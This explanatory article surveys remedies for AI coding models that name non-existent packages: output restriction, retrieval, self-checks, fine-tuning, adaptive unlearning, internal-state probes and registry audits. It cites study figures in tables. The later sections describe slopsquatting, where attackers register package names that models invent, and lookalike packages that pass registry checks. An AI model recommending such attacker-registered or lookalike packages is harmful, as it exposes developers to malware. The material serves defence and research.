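A restricted model asked for `serde_ultra` has to write some other name. This can be worse than writing the invented name, because `serde_ultra` would fail to install, while a real but unsuitable package installs without warning. Even with no added program restricting them, models make the same kind of substitution when they print a horse for the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist.

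The remedy is to add an entry such as "none of these" to the list. The model then has to give that entry enough probability, which brings back the trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection. A model that treats `serde_ultra` as real will seldom choose "none", while one that chooses "none" readily will also reject obscure real packages. The program could also measure how much probability it removes. In the example, it removed 90% at the third step, a sign that the model was about to produce an unlisted name.

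Restriction is more useful when the right answer is certain to be on the list. Xu and Bouyarmane had six models sort short texts into fixed categories from four public tests. In 21 of 24 combinations of model and test, a restricted method was the most accurate. But restricting an immediate answer can lower accuracy. On one test, Qwen3-8B scored 72.4% when it answered freely and 63.0% when restricted. It reached 73.8% when it reasoned freely first and only its final answer was restricted.

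### Retrieval and search

A program can also look up relevant entries and put them in the prompt, which is called retrieval. As with controlling the output, the list stays outside the model, but here the model can ignore the entries. Liu and colleagues compared retrieval with asking the model to check and correct its own answer. The table shows the share of named packages that did not exist.

| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-check | Both |
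|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% |

Retrieval helped most models only slightly, perhaps partly because ten retrieved packages show that those ten exist but give no evidence against an eleventh. CodeLlama, at 1.30%, appeared to improve more, but with both remedies it named only 231 packages instead of 1,004. Much of the improvement may have come from naming fewer packages, including fewer real ones.

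A tool that searches the complete list for an exact name gives better evidence, because any name it doesn't find is not on the list. Failing to find a name in an ordinary web search doesn't show this. The model also has to use the tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in Cipollone and colleagues' tests of PyTorch functions. A developer can avoid this problem by making the program look up every name automatically.

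### Training the model to avoid invented names

A practical advantage of training over these methods is that the improvement stays with the model wherever people run it. The usual approach is fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on answers selected because they contain no invented packages. Developers can also label invented names and train the model not to produce them. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* takes an answer that contains both real and invented packages and looks for a change to the model that preserves the real ones and suppresses the invented ones.

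Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call their version adaptive unlearning. It repeats a cycle:

1. The model answers programming requests and names the packages it needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI list.
3. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones and keeps the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
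4. When a request no longer leads to inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle continues.

In one example, a model that had suggested `wsgi` and `asgi` for a web project learned to suggest `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` instead. `wsgiref` already comes with Python, which illustrates that the lookup tests whether a name exists, not whether anyone needs to install it.

The next table shows how unlearning and fine-tuning affected invention rates and scores on programming tests. Liu and colleagues report the fine-tuning figures for models from the original 2024 package study. The evaluations of the two methods used different requests and tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

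| Method and model | Invented packages, before | After | Programming score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 72.6% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| Unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

Unlearning damaged programming ability far less than fine-tuning did. Both parts of the training mattered for the 7B model. When training only reinforced real names, 12.1% of packages were still invented, compared with 12.4% when it only suppressed invented names.

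The evidence that the improvement carries over to new tasks is weaker. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 requests and tested on 40 rewordings of those requests, so a model could succeed by learning the right packages for those tasks. The training also changed more than package names. In the 7B model, the probabilities for answers to general instructions shifted about 12 times as much as those for ordinary code.

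Programming scores do not measure whether a model has started to reject obscure real packages. Suppressing invented names could cause this, because they often share tokens with real ones. Training against `serde_ultra`, for example, might also make real `serde` packages less likely. If the model merely becomes more cautious, it accepts fewer invented packages but rejects more real ones, as in Guo and Li's analysis of memory.

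Refusal training has the same limitation, because it relies on signals that the model already has. Ordinary chat models have evidently had some of this training. When Raj and Sahu asked Llama 3.1 8B for ten invented packages, it suggested only one under the requested name. In six cases it offered real packages instead, and in three it switched to a similar name, such as `fastvector` for `fastvectorai`. Ten requests are too few for a reliable rate.

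Probes that read a model's internal states can flag doubtful names without a list, but using them to make the model abstain also removed many correct answers. Looking up a flagged name may therefore be more useful than refusing to answer. Probes also need suitable training examples. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but those trained on short answers did poorly on long ones.

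### Can the list itself be trusted?

Every method that uses a registry assumes that a listed name is safe. *Names Can Hurt* challenges this. Over 385 runs, the detector flagged 179 package mentions, half of which named packages already on PyPI. A lookup alone would have passed those. A second test caught them by checking each package's name and PyPI record, mainly the number of maintainers and whether the record linked to a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

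In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of these names, and all four led to old or unrelated packages. A model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files probably means `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package formats text tables and was last released in 2012. A membership check cannot detect this error because the model names a real package, but the wrong one.

The figure of one half needs some caution. The name `pil`, a confusion with the image package Pillow, accounts for 36 of the 90 or so flags on existing packages. Without it, the share falls to about 38%. Raj and Sahu call the flagged packages low-quality lookalikes but did not examine each one, and some may be legitimate specialist projects. They also report that their detector wrongly flags new packages, which have few maintainers on record and may lack a link. The second test therefore reduces false acceptance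 but increases false rejection.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection* handles this uncertainty by giving a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. On requests for obscure or invented libraries, its check of package records raised ten flags that a plain lookup missed. The flags concerned two real packages, each given about a 30% probability of being a problem. A developer might review such a package by hand without blocking it.

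An attacker can also add an invented name to the list by registering it after a model has started to suggest it. Churilov measured how often anyone registers such names. The names that all five tested models invented were accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. If publication attracted attackers, people should have registered those names more often than the unpublished ones. They registered 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each.

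The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication, because it could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Churilov did not inspect most of the new packages, so the number of attacks is unknown, but one package contained malware that npm later removed. The one package registered under a published name was empty.

Churilov's 1% is compatible with the one half in *Names Can Hurt* because the two figures count different things. Churilov counted names that did not exist when a model produced them and appeared later, while Raj and Sahu counted suspicious packages that already existed, many of them for years. A lookup is therefore good at catching newly invented names but poor at catching confusions with packages that already exist. Even a rate of 1% can matter, because an attacker can choose the names that models repeat most.

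Names registered after a model invents them are a particular problem for unlearning. If someone registers such a name before the training starts, the lookup labels it as real and the training reinforces it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend using an audited copy of the registry. Registries can also help by blocking the registration of such names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules already blocked all but 41 of the disclosed Python names.

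### Which remedy suits which inventory?

An audited copy of a list is safer than a live one but goes out of date. PyPI has grown since Liu and colleagues copied its list, so that copy would now block at least 150,000 real packages. A live lookup avoids that error but accepts a malicious package as soon as someone uploads it. A company can avoid both problems by restricting its models to packages it has reviewed, including private ones. Coding assistants suggested 34 names, and only one, Schipper's own unpublished package, was missing from the public registries. Recommendation services already use selective lists, and *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes restricting a model to items that are real and wanted, for example by leaving out old ones.

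Using the wrong list can be as harmful as using an outdated one. A program that allowed only names from the WHO's drug list could not write "morphine", and one that used the American list would reject "paracetamol", which Americans call acetaminophen. For software functions, the right list is the one for the installed version.

| Inventory | Suitable remedy | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Look up the item before answering whether it exists | The list changes with each release |
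| Functions in a library | Restrict names to those in the installed version | A real function that does the wrong thing |
| Packages | Live lookup with a check of the package's record, or a reviewed list | Lookalikes and newly uploaded malware |
| Drug names | Look up the name in the list for the right country | False statements about a real drug |
| Sections of a statute | Retrieve the section's text as it stood on the relevant date | A real section that does not support the claim |
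| Court cases | Search several databases and have a person read the decision | Real cases that the databases lack |

Restricting a model to the list suits functions best because their list is short, complete and fixed for each version. It would do little for statutes, because models rarely invent section numbers but often cite the wrong section. Retrieving the section's text at least lets the model or a reader check whether it supports the claim.

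Court cases have no complete public list, so a program that allowed only the cases in one database would block real decisions. A failed search should lead to "I could not find this case", not "this case does not exist". Probes could help decide which citations to search for first, since they need no list. But they respond largely to familiarity, so they would also flag real decisions that rarely appear in the model's training data, and someone would still have to search for each flagged citation.
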